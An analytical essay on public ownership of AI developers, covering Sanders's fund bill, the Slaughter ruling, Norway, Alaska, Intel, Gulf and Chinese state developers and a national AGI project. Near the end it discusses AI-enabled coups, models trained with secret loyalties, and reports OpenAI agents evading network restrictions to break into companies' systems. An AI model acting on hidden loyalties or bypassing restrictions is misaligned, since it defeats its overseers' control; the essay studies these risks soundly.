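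Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mint notes that SpaceX also told investors how much it depends on good relations with the US government. But SpaceX warned mainly about losing government business. Anthropic has little government business to lose, and warned that officials' opinion of it could drive away private customers and partners. Anthropic expects some of that damage even if a court or the government later reverses the action. The special shares that protect its founders from being outvoted by investors would not stop those customers from leaving.

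## Whether a public shareholder can be independent of the government

The US government disrupted Anthropic's business in 2026 without owning any shares in it. Some people who want the public to own part of the AI industry hope for a fund or commission that would hold shares for citizens and not take orders from the president. Whether it could be independent depends on who appoints the people who run it, who can dismiss them and what its shares allow it to do.

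### The proposals of 2026

The most ambitious proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would put the government's half of each large AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as models, so it would also apply to Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI.

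OpenAI's proposals are much less specific. In April it suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Tech Policy Press called the mechanisms vague, and OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted its competitors to hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that none had indicated they would.

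President Trump has been enthusiastic about public ownership but has given few specifics. In June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In November he said he would have loved the government to own part of Nvidia, though he worried about a lawsuit.

India's government is reportedly interested in owning part of Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages. The government already supplies Sarvam with subsidised computing, so a stake would make it both a supplier and a part-owner.

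The table compares the American proposals with the stake that the government bought in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

| Proposal | Size | Votes and board seats | Who would use the votes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | 50% of each large AI company | Half the votes in every class of shares, and all the seats they can win | Seven commissioners whom the president appoints | A bill that has not passed |
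| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | An idea for discussion |
| OpenAI's reported stake | 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of its competitors | No board seats | Not specified | No deal announced |
| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No plan for an AI developer announced |
| Intel | 9.9% | Votes that mostly follow the board's advice, and no seats | The Commerce Department | In force since August 2025 |

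Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, so a new version would have better prospects, though Trump could veto it. In December, Sanders promised that in January he would revive a different bill, which would ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

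### What half the shares would bring

Half the votes is one vote short of a majority, but in most companies it would be enough to win. Suppose a founder has 85% of the votes, about as many as Musk has at SpaceX. The bill gives the fund half of every class of shares, including those with ten votes each. This leaves the founder with 42.5% of the votes, other investors with 7.5% and the fund with 50%. The founder can then at best tie with the fund, and only if every other investor sides with the founder. If the other investors cast only half their votes, the fund wins with 50 of every 96.25 votes cast, or about 52%.

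Anthropic would be a harder case, because an independent trust holds special shares that elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic would have to issue the fund an equal number of these shares. The trust and the commission would then have equal power over the four seats, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie. The bill is meant to make developers serve the public, but a tie could block the trust, the one shareholder that already has this task.

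Sanders's bill also taxes every share issue after the initial transfer, although he calls that transfer a one-time tax. Whenever a company sold a share to an investor or gave one to an employee, it would have to give the fund another, so that the fund always owned half. The public would in effect own half of any new money the company raised, at the earlier shareholders' expense. In Anthropic's $81.3 billion share sale, that half would have been about $40.7 billion. This is a heavy charge on companies that must keep raising capital and that pay many of their staff in stock. It would be lighter for Google, which can fund much of its research from advertising, although the bill would also cut its AI business off from that money.

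### Where the cash would come from

Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, which puts the companies' total value at $14 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion.

That is $1,023 for each of about 342 million residents. By the same arithmetic, a 5% stake in all these companies would yield about $102 a person. A 5% stake in Anthropic alone, at its November valuation of $2 trillion, would yield less than $15.

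The fund could get the $350 billion only if the companies paid dividends or it sold shares. Sanders told reporters, including Roll Call's, that the money would come from dividends, and conceded that many AI firms don't make a profit. A developer that paid no dividends would contribute nothing, however valuable its shares became. Dividends go to all shareholders equally, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. If dividends averaged 1% of the companies' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person.

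Many technology companies return cash to investors by buying back shares rather than paying dividends. If the fund held 100 of a company's 200 shares and the company bought back 10 of the 100 in private hands, the fund's stake would rise from 50% to 52.6%. The buyback would give the government a majority, but the fund would receive none of the cash.

The commission could use its votes to choose directors who favoured dividends. But money paid to shareholders can't pay for computing or safety tests, so a commission under pressure to deliver $1,000 a person might leave too little money for the safety work it was meant to promote. The fund could also sell shares, although Roll Call reports that the bill forbids this. The bill's actual wording, that no payout "shall require" a sale, is slightly weaker. Selling 5% of the fund every year would gradually turn it back into a minority shareholder.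 Congress could instead borrow the money or raise other taxes, but then the payments would no longer be a share of AI's profits.

Spending on the other things Sanders promises would also reduce the $1,000 payment. His bill lets Congress divide the payout between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing.

### From nomination to dismissal

The Senate majority leader would submit lists of candidates for four of the commission's seven seats, and the Speaker of the House would submit lists for the other three. Particular seats would go to people with experience in labour, fund management, AI, privacy and public safety or national security. The president would have 30 days after receiving each list to nominate someone from it, and the Senate would then vote. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

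Members would serve five years. They could not own shares in a large AI company, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

These rules protect the commission fairly well against the companies, but less well against politicians, even as written. The bill doesn't require a list to contain more than one name, so a congressional leader could leave the president no choice. It also sets no deadline for submitting a list, so a leader who disliked the president could keep seats empty by not submitting one. The bill doesn't stagger the terms either. If the Senate confirmed all seven members together, their terms would end together, and one president might appoint the whole commission while the next appointed no one.

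The Supreme Court removed the main safeguard eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. In March 2025, Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without accusing her of misconduct. The law that created the FTC allowed dismissal only on the three grounds that Sanders later put in his bill, and a 1935 precedent, Humphrey's Executor, had upheld such limits. The court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter on 29 June 2026. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, it held that Congress can't limit the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

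A court would probably treat the work of Sanders's commission as executive power, though Sanders might reply that it would vote shares, as any investor does, and would not regulate anybody. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates involves executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In a separate case, the Supreme Court ruled narrowly that Trump had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to answer accusations before he fired her, according to the National Constitution Center. Sanders's commission looks much more like the FTC. It would sit inside the Treasury, manage property that the government had collected as a tax, and use its votes to promote public safety and workers' welfare.

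The limit of four members from one party is a weak substitute. It prevents the president from filling all seven seats with allies, but he can still dismiss three opponents and leave their seats empty. By early 2026, Trump had dismissed 16 Democrats from bodies with rules on party balance, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*. When a reporter asked in March 2025 whether Trump would appoint Democrats to such bodies, his press secretary replied "No" (The Washington Times, 2025).

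A president could also disable the commission. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar, 2026) describes how the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, had too few members to decide cases after one retired and Trump removed another. Sanders's bill sets no quorum and doesn't provide for anyone else to vote the shares if all seven seats are empty. A president friendly to the industry could dismiss the commissioners, and private shareholders would again win every vote.

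Supporters of public ownership should take one argument for the court's ruling seriously. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Roberts wrote that officials stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officials. Sanders also wants the commission's decisions to be accountable to the public. Voters could not vote out a commissioner with a protected five-year term, but they can punish a president for what the commission does. However, a presidential election is a blunt way to correct a mistake in how the government votes its shares, and public choice theory predicts that few voters would notice such a mistake.

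After Slaughter, commissioners can still be independent in the sense that they have no financial ties to the companies, Congress has some say in their selection and they publish their votes, but they are not free to defy the president. Lawfare draws the same conclusion about proposals for an AI regulator led by commissioners protected from removal, which the decision has ruled out.

### Norway's fund

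Norway's oil fund is the usual model for arm's-length public ownership. It has about $2 trillion and owns, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. Norway's parliament sets its rules, the central bank runs it, and ministers don't choose individual shares. An appointed Council on Ethics recommends excluding companies that, for example, contribute to serious human rights abuses or make certain weapons, and the central bank's board decides.

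The arrangement came under strain in 2025. During an election campaign that summer, Norwegian newspapers reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that serviced fighter jets. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked for a review. The fund sold some of its Israeli shares, then excluded five Israeli banks and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department complained, and a Republican senator threatened Norway with tariffs.

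In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. Stoltenberg feared the existing rules might eventually force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. These companies' business with the Israeli government had drawn similar criticism, but together they made up a large part of the fund.

Norway's politicians didn't tell the fund how to vote its Microsoft shares, and they changed its ethics rules in an open parliamentary vote. But they changed them when following the rules threatened to become expensive. An ethics rule is easier to keep when it applies to a few small companies than when it applies to those that earn much of the fund's money. If a fund owned only AI companies, its ethics rules would always apply to the companies it relied on for its returns.

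Norway's fund also has three advantages that Sanders's would lack. It invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate most of what it owns. It isn't allowed to hold more than 10% of the votes in a company, so it can't run one. And it can sell its shares if it objects to a company's conduct, whereas a fund that must keep a 50% stake in every developer can only argue with the managers or replace them.

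Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports a further objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, but Sanders would take shares from private investors. This dispute over who deserves the money affects the fund's independence only in that companies that had lost half their shares would have more reason to fight for control of it than oil companies had in Norway.

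### Alaska's dividend

Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a special payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. It fell because politicians decided to spend more of the fund's income on other things, not because the fund lost two-thirds of its value.

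A formula in state law used to determine Alaska's dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually, regardless of the formula, and that the governor can veto it. Since then, legislators have argued almost every year about how to divide the fund's income between dividends and public services. Sanders's bill would give Congress the same choice every year, on a much larger scale.

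Alaska's governor can also influence the people who run the state's fund. The governor appoints all six trustees, including two from the cabinet. In December 2021 the trustees dismissed the fund's successful chief executive, Angela Rodell. She had warned against withdrawing more than the law's limit while Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted larger dividends, and she called her dismissal political retribution. The trustees and the governor denied it.

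The dividend gives ordinary people a reason to watch the fund. In 1999, more than 80% of Alaskan voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Downs predicted that voters would ignore such matters, but this case was an exception because each voter could see what the plan might cost them. The same interest could work against safety. If every American received $1,023 a year from AI companies, a safety rule that reduced the companies' value by 10% would cost each person about $102 a year. Politicians would hear about the lost $102 more often than about an accident that the rule had prevented.

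### The stake in Intel

The US government's stake in Intel is the closest American example of public ownership in the AI supply chain. In early August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past business ties to China. Days later, Trump proposed that Intel give the government a tenth of the company. Tan agreed, and he kept his job after Trump dropped the demand.

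The government acquired 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, little of which was new money. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* reports that $5.7 billion came from grants already awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government paid $20.47 a share, about a sixth below the market price. In return, it gave up enforceable contract rights to share in Intel's profits and to reclaim earlier grants under some conditions, and it promised not to use its shares for control.

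On paper, those shares give the government very little control, on terms close to those of a passive investor. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also has a warrant, a right to buy another 5% cheaply, but can use it only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This was meant to discourage Intel from selling them. But the pressure on Tan that August came from the president's office, and shareholder agreements do not limit what that office can do.

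The government's stake in Intel reached a value of $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. At the lower value, the paper profit is about $32 billion, or $94 for every American. Axios points out that other chip stocks also rose sharply, so the gain doesn't show that the government improved Intel.

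The government's stake in Intel created the kind of situation that worries critics. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares. Nvidia needs export licences from the same administration that owned a tenth of Intel. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the government had played no part, and the companies had a commercial reason for the investment because they planned to design chips together. The government's own antitrust officials then had to approve an investment that benefited the government as a shareholder, and they did. Nothing suggests they were wrong to approve it, but outsiders have less reason to trust the decision than if the government had owned no shares.

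The government has since bought stakes in many more companies. CBS News cites a Cato Institute count of 41, including GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that Washington had many dealmakers "and no chief investment officer". Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven notes that a president can't create one by executive order, and no formal fund exists. The officials who negotiate with companies therefore also hold the stakes, the opposite of Norway's arrangement.

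Nvidia shows how little difference a shareholding can make. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that in November 2026 the company's board dismissed Huang over alleged misconduct and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House. The government owned no Nvidia shares at the time. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, according to CBS News, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments. If the government had been a shareholder, it could have presented the same lobbying as an owner's normal concern for its investment.

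### Shareholder and regulator

DeHaven compares a government that owns shares in companies it regulates to a referee with a stake in the teams. The conflict would be immediate for OpenAI. When the Financial Times reported the 5% plan, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour.

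One reply is that every government already profits from the companies it regulates. The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it has long had a larger claim on an American developer's profits than a 5% stake would give it. If that claim doesn't corrupt regulators, it is not obvious why a smaller one would.

The difference is that the tax applies to all companies. Suppose regulators delay a developer's model, and as a result the developer loses $10 billion in profit and a competitor gains $8 billion. All these figures are invented and based on the assumption that both companies pay tax at the full rate and pass on their after-tax profits to shareholders.

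| What the government owns | Its loss from the delay ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| No shares | 0.42 |
| 5% of both companies | 0.50 |
| 5% of the delayed developer only | 0.82 |
| 50% of both companies | 1.21 |
| 50% of the delayed developer only | 4.37 |

A government that owns no shares recovers most of the lost tax from the competitor. Owning 5% of one developer nearly doubles the government's loss, while owning 5% of both increases it by less than a fifth. This supports OpenAI's wish to include its competitors and Sanders's decision to cover the whole industry, because an owner with equal stakes in competing developers has little reason to favour one of them.

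Holding equal stakes in every developer doesn't remove the government's conflict of interest when a rule affects all of them. If a safety law reduced the industry's profits by $50 billion, the government would lose $10.5 billion in tax if it owned no shares. Its total loss would be about $12.5 billion if it owned 5% of every company, and more than $30 billion if it owned half. The government would also gain from high prices, since a price war between two developers it half owned would cost it money on both stakes. The bill's ban on coordinating competitors wouldn't solve this, because a regulator can be slow to investigate companies without coordinating them.

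Officials don't personally lose the money, so the figures show only the direction of the pressure. The pressure may be stronger than the figures imply, because a share price is public every day and a president who has boasted about a profitable stake will not want to explain a loss. It is weaker if the officials who regulate developers do not answer to those who manage the shares.

### Limiting what the state can do with its shares

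The simplest remedy is to give the public non-voting shares. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, notes that Altman's idea of public equity leaves out the board positions that Sanders wants. Without votes, a president could not choose directors, and it would matter much less who could dismiss the fund's managers. But the financial conflict in the table would remain, and the public would lack what Sanders calls "the ability to stand up and say no". As a source of income, non-voting shares resemble a profits tax that the company can postpone by not paying dividends. A tax on all companies would be harder to avoid.

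Congress could combine the two approaches by giving the fund's shares votes only as long as the law protected its managers from dismissal. If a court struck down that protection, the shares would lose their votes, and the president would gain control of a source of income rather than half the votes in every developer. No one has tested such a rule, and companies would have a strong incentive to challenge the protection in court to remove the fund's votes.

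Another remedy is to keep the fund outside the federal government. Congress could require developers to give the shares to a private trust with a fixed purpose, although a court might still treat the trust as part of the government if federal officials appointed its trustees. If someone else appointed them, the trust would face the same objection as nonprofit control, that it answers to nobody. The states could instead hold the shares in separate funds. A president couldn't dismiss the trustees of these funds, but Alaska's experience suggests that some governors would try to influence their own states' trustees.

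The shares could also go directly to citizens. Axios mentions the possibility of putting them in "Trump accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. At Sanders's valuation, each resident would receive shares worth about $20,500. No commissioner would vote them, and no president could take them back. But most people would not study the questions they were voting on, and many would want to sell. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state firms in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and much of the industry ended up with a few owners. A ten-year ban on selling would delay this but would leave poorer people with wealth they couldn't use.

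A golden share would take the opposite approach and give the state a veto but no income, which would remove the profit motive from its decisions. Britain has held such shares in the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce since it privatised them in the 1980s, mainly to limit foreign control, and both companies have otherwise run themselves. With a golden share in an AI developer, the state could veto a short list of acts, such as releasing a model that had failed a required safety test or selling the company to a foreign government.

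Whether such a veto stays narrow depends on its terms. U.S. Steel's golden share, which kept the Illinois plant open, covers closing plants and moving jobs abroad. The company's charter assigns the veto to Trump by name while he is president. A safety veto would be harder to misuse if a technical agency held it and had to publish its reasons, and if the veto lapsed within a month unless a court agreed. The president could still dismiss the agency's head under Slaughter, so the court would be the more important protection.

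A law that applied to every developer could achieve much the same as a golden share, and it would also bind developers that refused to issue one. The share's main advantage is that it can cover decisions that are hard to define in advance, such as a merger that would give a careless owner control of a dangerous model. A president could also abuse that flexibility, which is why the list of decisions the share covers should be short.

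Finally, Congress could state that public ownership doesn't exempt a company from liability or antitrust law. American courts have started from roughly this position since 1824, when the Supreme Court held that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign privileges in that company's business. The legal protection that Sanders's bill gives the fund's representatives doesn't shield the companies from claims by customers or victims. The bill also bans using the fund's money to bail out a failing AI company, although Congress could still fund a bailout from other sources.

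Keeping ordinary law in force matters most because people outside the federal government can enforce it. A federal regulator may hesitate to reduce the value of the government's shares, but a state attorney general has no such reason to hesitate, and neither does a hospital whose computers were attacked with the help of an AI model. Their lawsuits would not depend on who sat on the commission or whether the president had dismissed its members.

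## When the state is the developer

A government that only owns shares in an AI developer leaves others to build the models. Governments in the Gulf and China have set up their own developers, and some Americans want the US government to merge the leading companies into one national project. Supporters of an American project count on courts, elections and rival parties to control it, but the Gulf and Chinese governments face few of these checks.

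### The Gulf's developers

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute is the clearest example of a state developer. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body that also sets the emirate's research policy. In 2023 its Falcon models briefly led a popular ranking of models that anyone can download. The largest Falcon model that year had 180 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training, while the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in 2025, had 34 billion.

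G42, also in Abu Dhabi, has outside shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. He also chairs the investment company MGX and the Abu Dhabi council on AI that oversees it. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain.

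In both countries, the developers therefore answer largely to the people who run them. The Emirati federal assembly only advises, and the rulers choose half its members. The Saudi king appoints all of the Shura Council, which is also advisory. The table also includes two Chinese developers, one the state controls and one in which state funds hold shares.

| Developer | Who appoints the leadership | Who can question it | How near the frontier |
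|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | The Abu Dhabi government | The same government and its auditors | Well behind |
| G42 | A board under Sheikh Tahnoun | Its shareholders, including Microsoft | Well behind, and partly built on other developers' models |
| MGX | A board under Sheikh Tahnoun | A council under Sheikh Tahnoun | Builds no models, but owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
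| Humain | A board under the crown prince | A state fund under the crown prince | Well behind, with a focus on Arabic |
| China Telecom | The Communist Party and the state | The same bodies, and minority shareholders with little power | Behind China's private developers |
| Zhipu | Shareholders, with the founders as the largest group | Regulators and investors in Hong Kong, where it is listed | Among the best in China, behind the best American models |

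Even a developer wholly owned by one state can depend on another, and the strongest outside check on the Gulf developers has come from the US government. G42 removed Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology, and both G42 and Humain needed US export licences for their most advanced chips.

The Gulf states have ample money, but their own models still trail the leading ones. Chips and experienced researchers are harder to obtain, and a government that wants a share of AI's profits can more easily buy a stake in a leading American company than build a rival. In 2025 G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, which they had built on a model from Alibaba, a private Chinese company.

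### China's partial ownership

China's government owns part of many AI developers but owns few outright. Funds owned by Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities have invested in Zhipu. State bodies have also bought special management shares, stakes of about 1% that give them much more influence than their size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese company and received one of its three board seats. Another fund later bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. ByteDance and Alibaba both build leading Chinese models, but these stakes are in companies that run media services, and it isn't public how much control they give the state over model training.

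China Telecom, which the central government controls, has trained large models on Chinese-made chips. Private developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done better, but this is only weak evidence that full state control is a handicap, because a state telephone company had other reasons to start behind. Zhipu has also stayed competitive while taking a good deal of state money.

A Cairo Review article predicts that Beijing will keep steering private developers from outside, through a "strategic exoskeleton" of state computing, standards and purchasing. It lists conditions that could lead to stricter control, including a developer that becomes indispensable while resisting guidance, a serious cyber or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, or an American breakthrough while China depends on firms with other priorities. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licences and deepen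 the party's presence in the company before any seizure.

The same article finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has engineers inside the US National Security Agency. An adversary can therefore infer little from private ownership about whether a developer works for its government's armed forces.

### The case for one Western project

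Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the leading American developers will merge, Congress will spend trillions on chips and power, and a coalition of democracies will form. He favors a national project mainly because he thinks a start-up has no hope of protecting its models from an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. He also wants a chain of command, because he doesn't think a company's chief executive should be in charge of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

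Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026. It is hard to say whether he was right, because if a theft occurred, neither the thief nor the victim would have much reason to disclose it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which protection against a determined state requires level four or five. When he wrote, no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Levels four and five can require windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, and vetting of employees' finances and private lives. Belfield doubts that a company would impose this on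 its staff unless the government made its competitors do the same.

The other arguments are that a single project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it could more easily delay a release, and that an elected government has a better claim than a company to make decisions that affect everybody. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines a project under direct US control, notes that private development goes ahead with minimal oversight. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

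Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot, for which the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance. If the pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers could buy those chips a generation later. A company could still legally train a frontier model, but it would not be able to get the hardware.

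One researcher ranks private, US-only and allied projects on seven properties. He judges the US-only project better than the private one on legitimacy, security and safety, but worse on feasibility, resistance to misuse, and the risk of provoking a race or a war. He ranks the allied project first on everything except security, where the US-only project leads, and feasibility, where the allied project comes last. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says specialists have reached no consensus.

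Much of the allied project's advantage depends on what the allies could stop. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others, who could object or leave. An ally's exit would hurt the project, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips. But the data centres would be in the United States, under American guard, so an ally that left could withhold the next generation of chips but could not control a model that already existed. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and the United States denied them access to the weapon after the war.

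Forethought, a research organisation, has looked at Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as another model. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding a further 12.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision but could not make the important ones alone. A rule like this would give the allies more than consultation, so an American president might refuse it.

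It is uncertain whether any such project is coming. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments still mostly buy them rather than produce them. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because it would be expensive and bring lawsuits.

### The case against one project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reviews the same arguments and finds most of them inconclusive. For example, a merger could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. In a scenario with invented figures, the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in 36 months and China in 42, leaving six months for extra testing. Pooling all American computing power might save eight months and extend the lead to 14. But if China responded by pooling its own and saved ten, the lead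 would shrink to four. A merged project would also be more bureaucratic, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

Security is just as uncertain. If each of four developers had an independent 20% chance of losing its model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

A single project with a 20% risk looks far safer than four companies that each have the same risk, but Forethought expects the single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead require strong protection at all four companies and help them pay for it. If that cut each company's risk to 5%, their combined risk would be about 19%, slightly less than the single project's 20%.

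Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

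A well-designed project could reduce the problem. For example, it could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But a state project would make its models available only as long as its policy required it, whereas a company has to sell its products to avoid bankruptcy. Forethought asks what would make a project keep to such limits once it became very powerful.

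Aschenbrenner's answer was the American constitution, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes his remark that its checks and balances have survived more than 200 years of technological revolutions. But in all those revolutions, governments still needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders.

### When a leader no longer needs people to obey

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a small group seize power, because it could replace the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. The argument has five steps:

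1. A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians to carry out the plan.
2. Some of them may refuse, delay or leak the plan, and the fear of this deters leaders from trying.
3. AI systems will become able to do much of this work.
4. The systems will obey whoever controls their training and instructions.
5. Nobody outside the group will have systems good enough to discover the plan or resist it.

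If all five hold, whoever controls the only such system faces much weaker checks than any leader does today.

History supports the first two steps. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers were slow to carry out their orders, and legislators got into the building and voted the decree down within hours. The constitutional court later cited the troops' passivity as one reason the attempt failed. But soldiers often do obey, and many coups have succeeded.

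Suppose a plan needs *n* people, each of whom would independently refuse or leak it with probability *r*. The plan survives with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 4% for 20 people and *r* = 15%. If AI takes over 15 of the 20 jobs and always obeys, the probability rises to 44%. If there is an even chance that the AI refuses, it falls to 22%. In reality, one general's refusal encourages others, so people don't decide independently and the numbers show only the direction of the effect.

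The claim that AI will be able to replace the people needed to seize power is a forecast. Current systems can write code, search records and attack computers, but they can't physically control a street. A plan that relied on surveillance and control of communications would need fewer soldiers than one that relied on tanks, so AI might help someone seize power before robot armies exist.

Obedience is the most uncertain step. Developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests, and a model that refused to help with a coup would be a new obstacle to one. But the people who train a model can also remove its refusals, or keep a version without them. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about secret loyalties, in which a model behaves normally until it has a chance to help the person who arranged its training. AI systems also don't reliably do what their owners want. Rosenbacke and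 colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of two companies' systems without a human directing each step. A plotter couldn't count on such agents, but their unreliability is a poor safeguard against a coup.

This argument also applies to leaders who don't hold public office. The head of a company has access to its newest models before anyone else and can give orders to the people who train them. He has no army, but he could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, and an army could later buy it. The argument therefore supports limits on a founder who cannot be dismissed as much as limits on a president. It counts against a single national project because that project would combine a company's control over training with a president's legal authority and armed forces. Five private developers would divide control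 over training, though each would still need internal limits.

### What the safeguards need

Several developers can check one another only if their models are about equally capable, because a rival that is a year behind may not recognise what the leader's model is doing. They also need separate owners and the freedom to test each other's models and publish the results. Buying from several suppliers protects a government only if no single supplier's system can act without the others, which makes military equipment slower and more expensive. If each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of being secretly under a plotter's control, a plotter who needs all three has a 0.1% chance of success, compared with about 27% if any one is enough.

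Another proposal is to divide authority over a model's instructions and training, so that no one can change them alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which favours a national project, calls for an equivalent of the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from using superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is a poor model for this, because an American president can order a strike alone, and the rules that require two people apply to those who carry out the order. To restrain a leader, someone the leader can't dismiss would have to approve changes to both training and written instructions. The models would also need protection from theft by insiders, or a leader could run a copy without the restrictions.

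Chips could enforce this kind of division. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. He presents them as a way to prevent chip diversion, but in an allied project they could also give each government a veto, which would be a stronger right than the consultation he expects the allies to receive. The veto would not cover the model's use after training unless the chips that ran it had the same lock.

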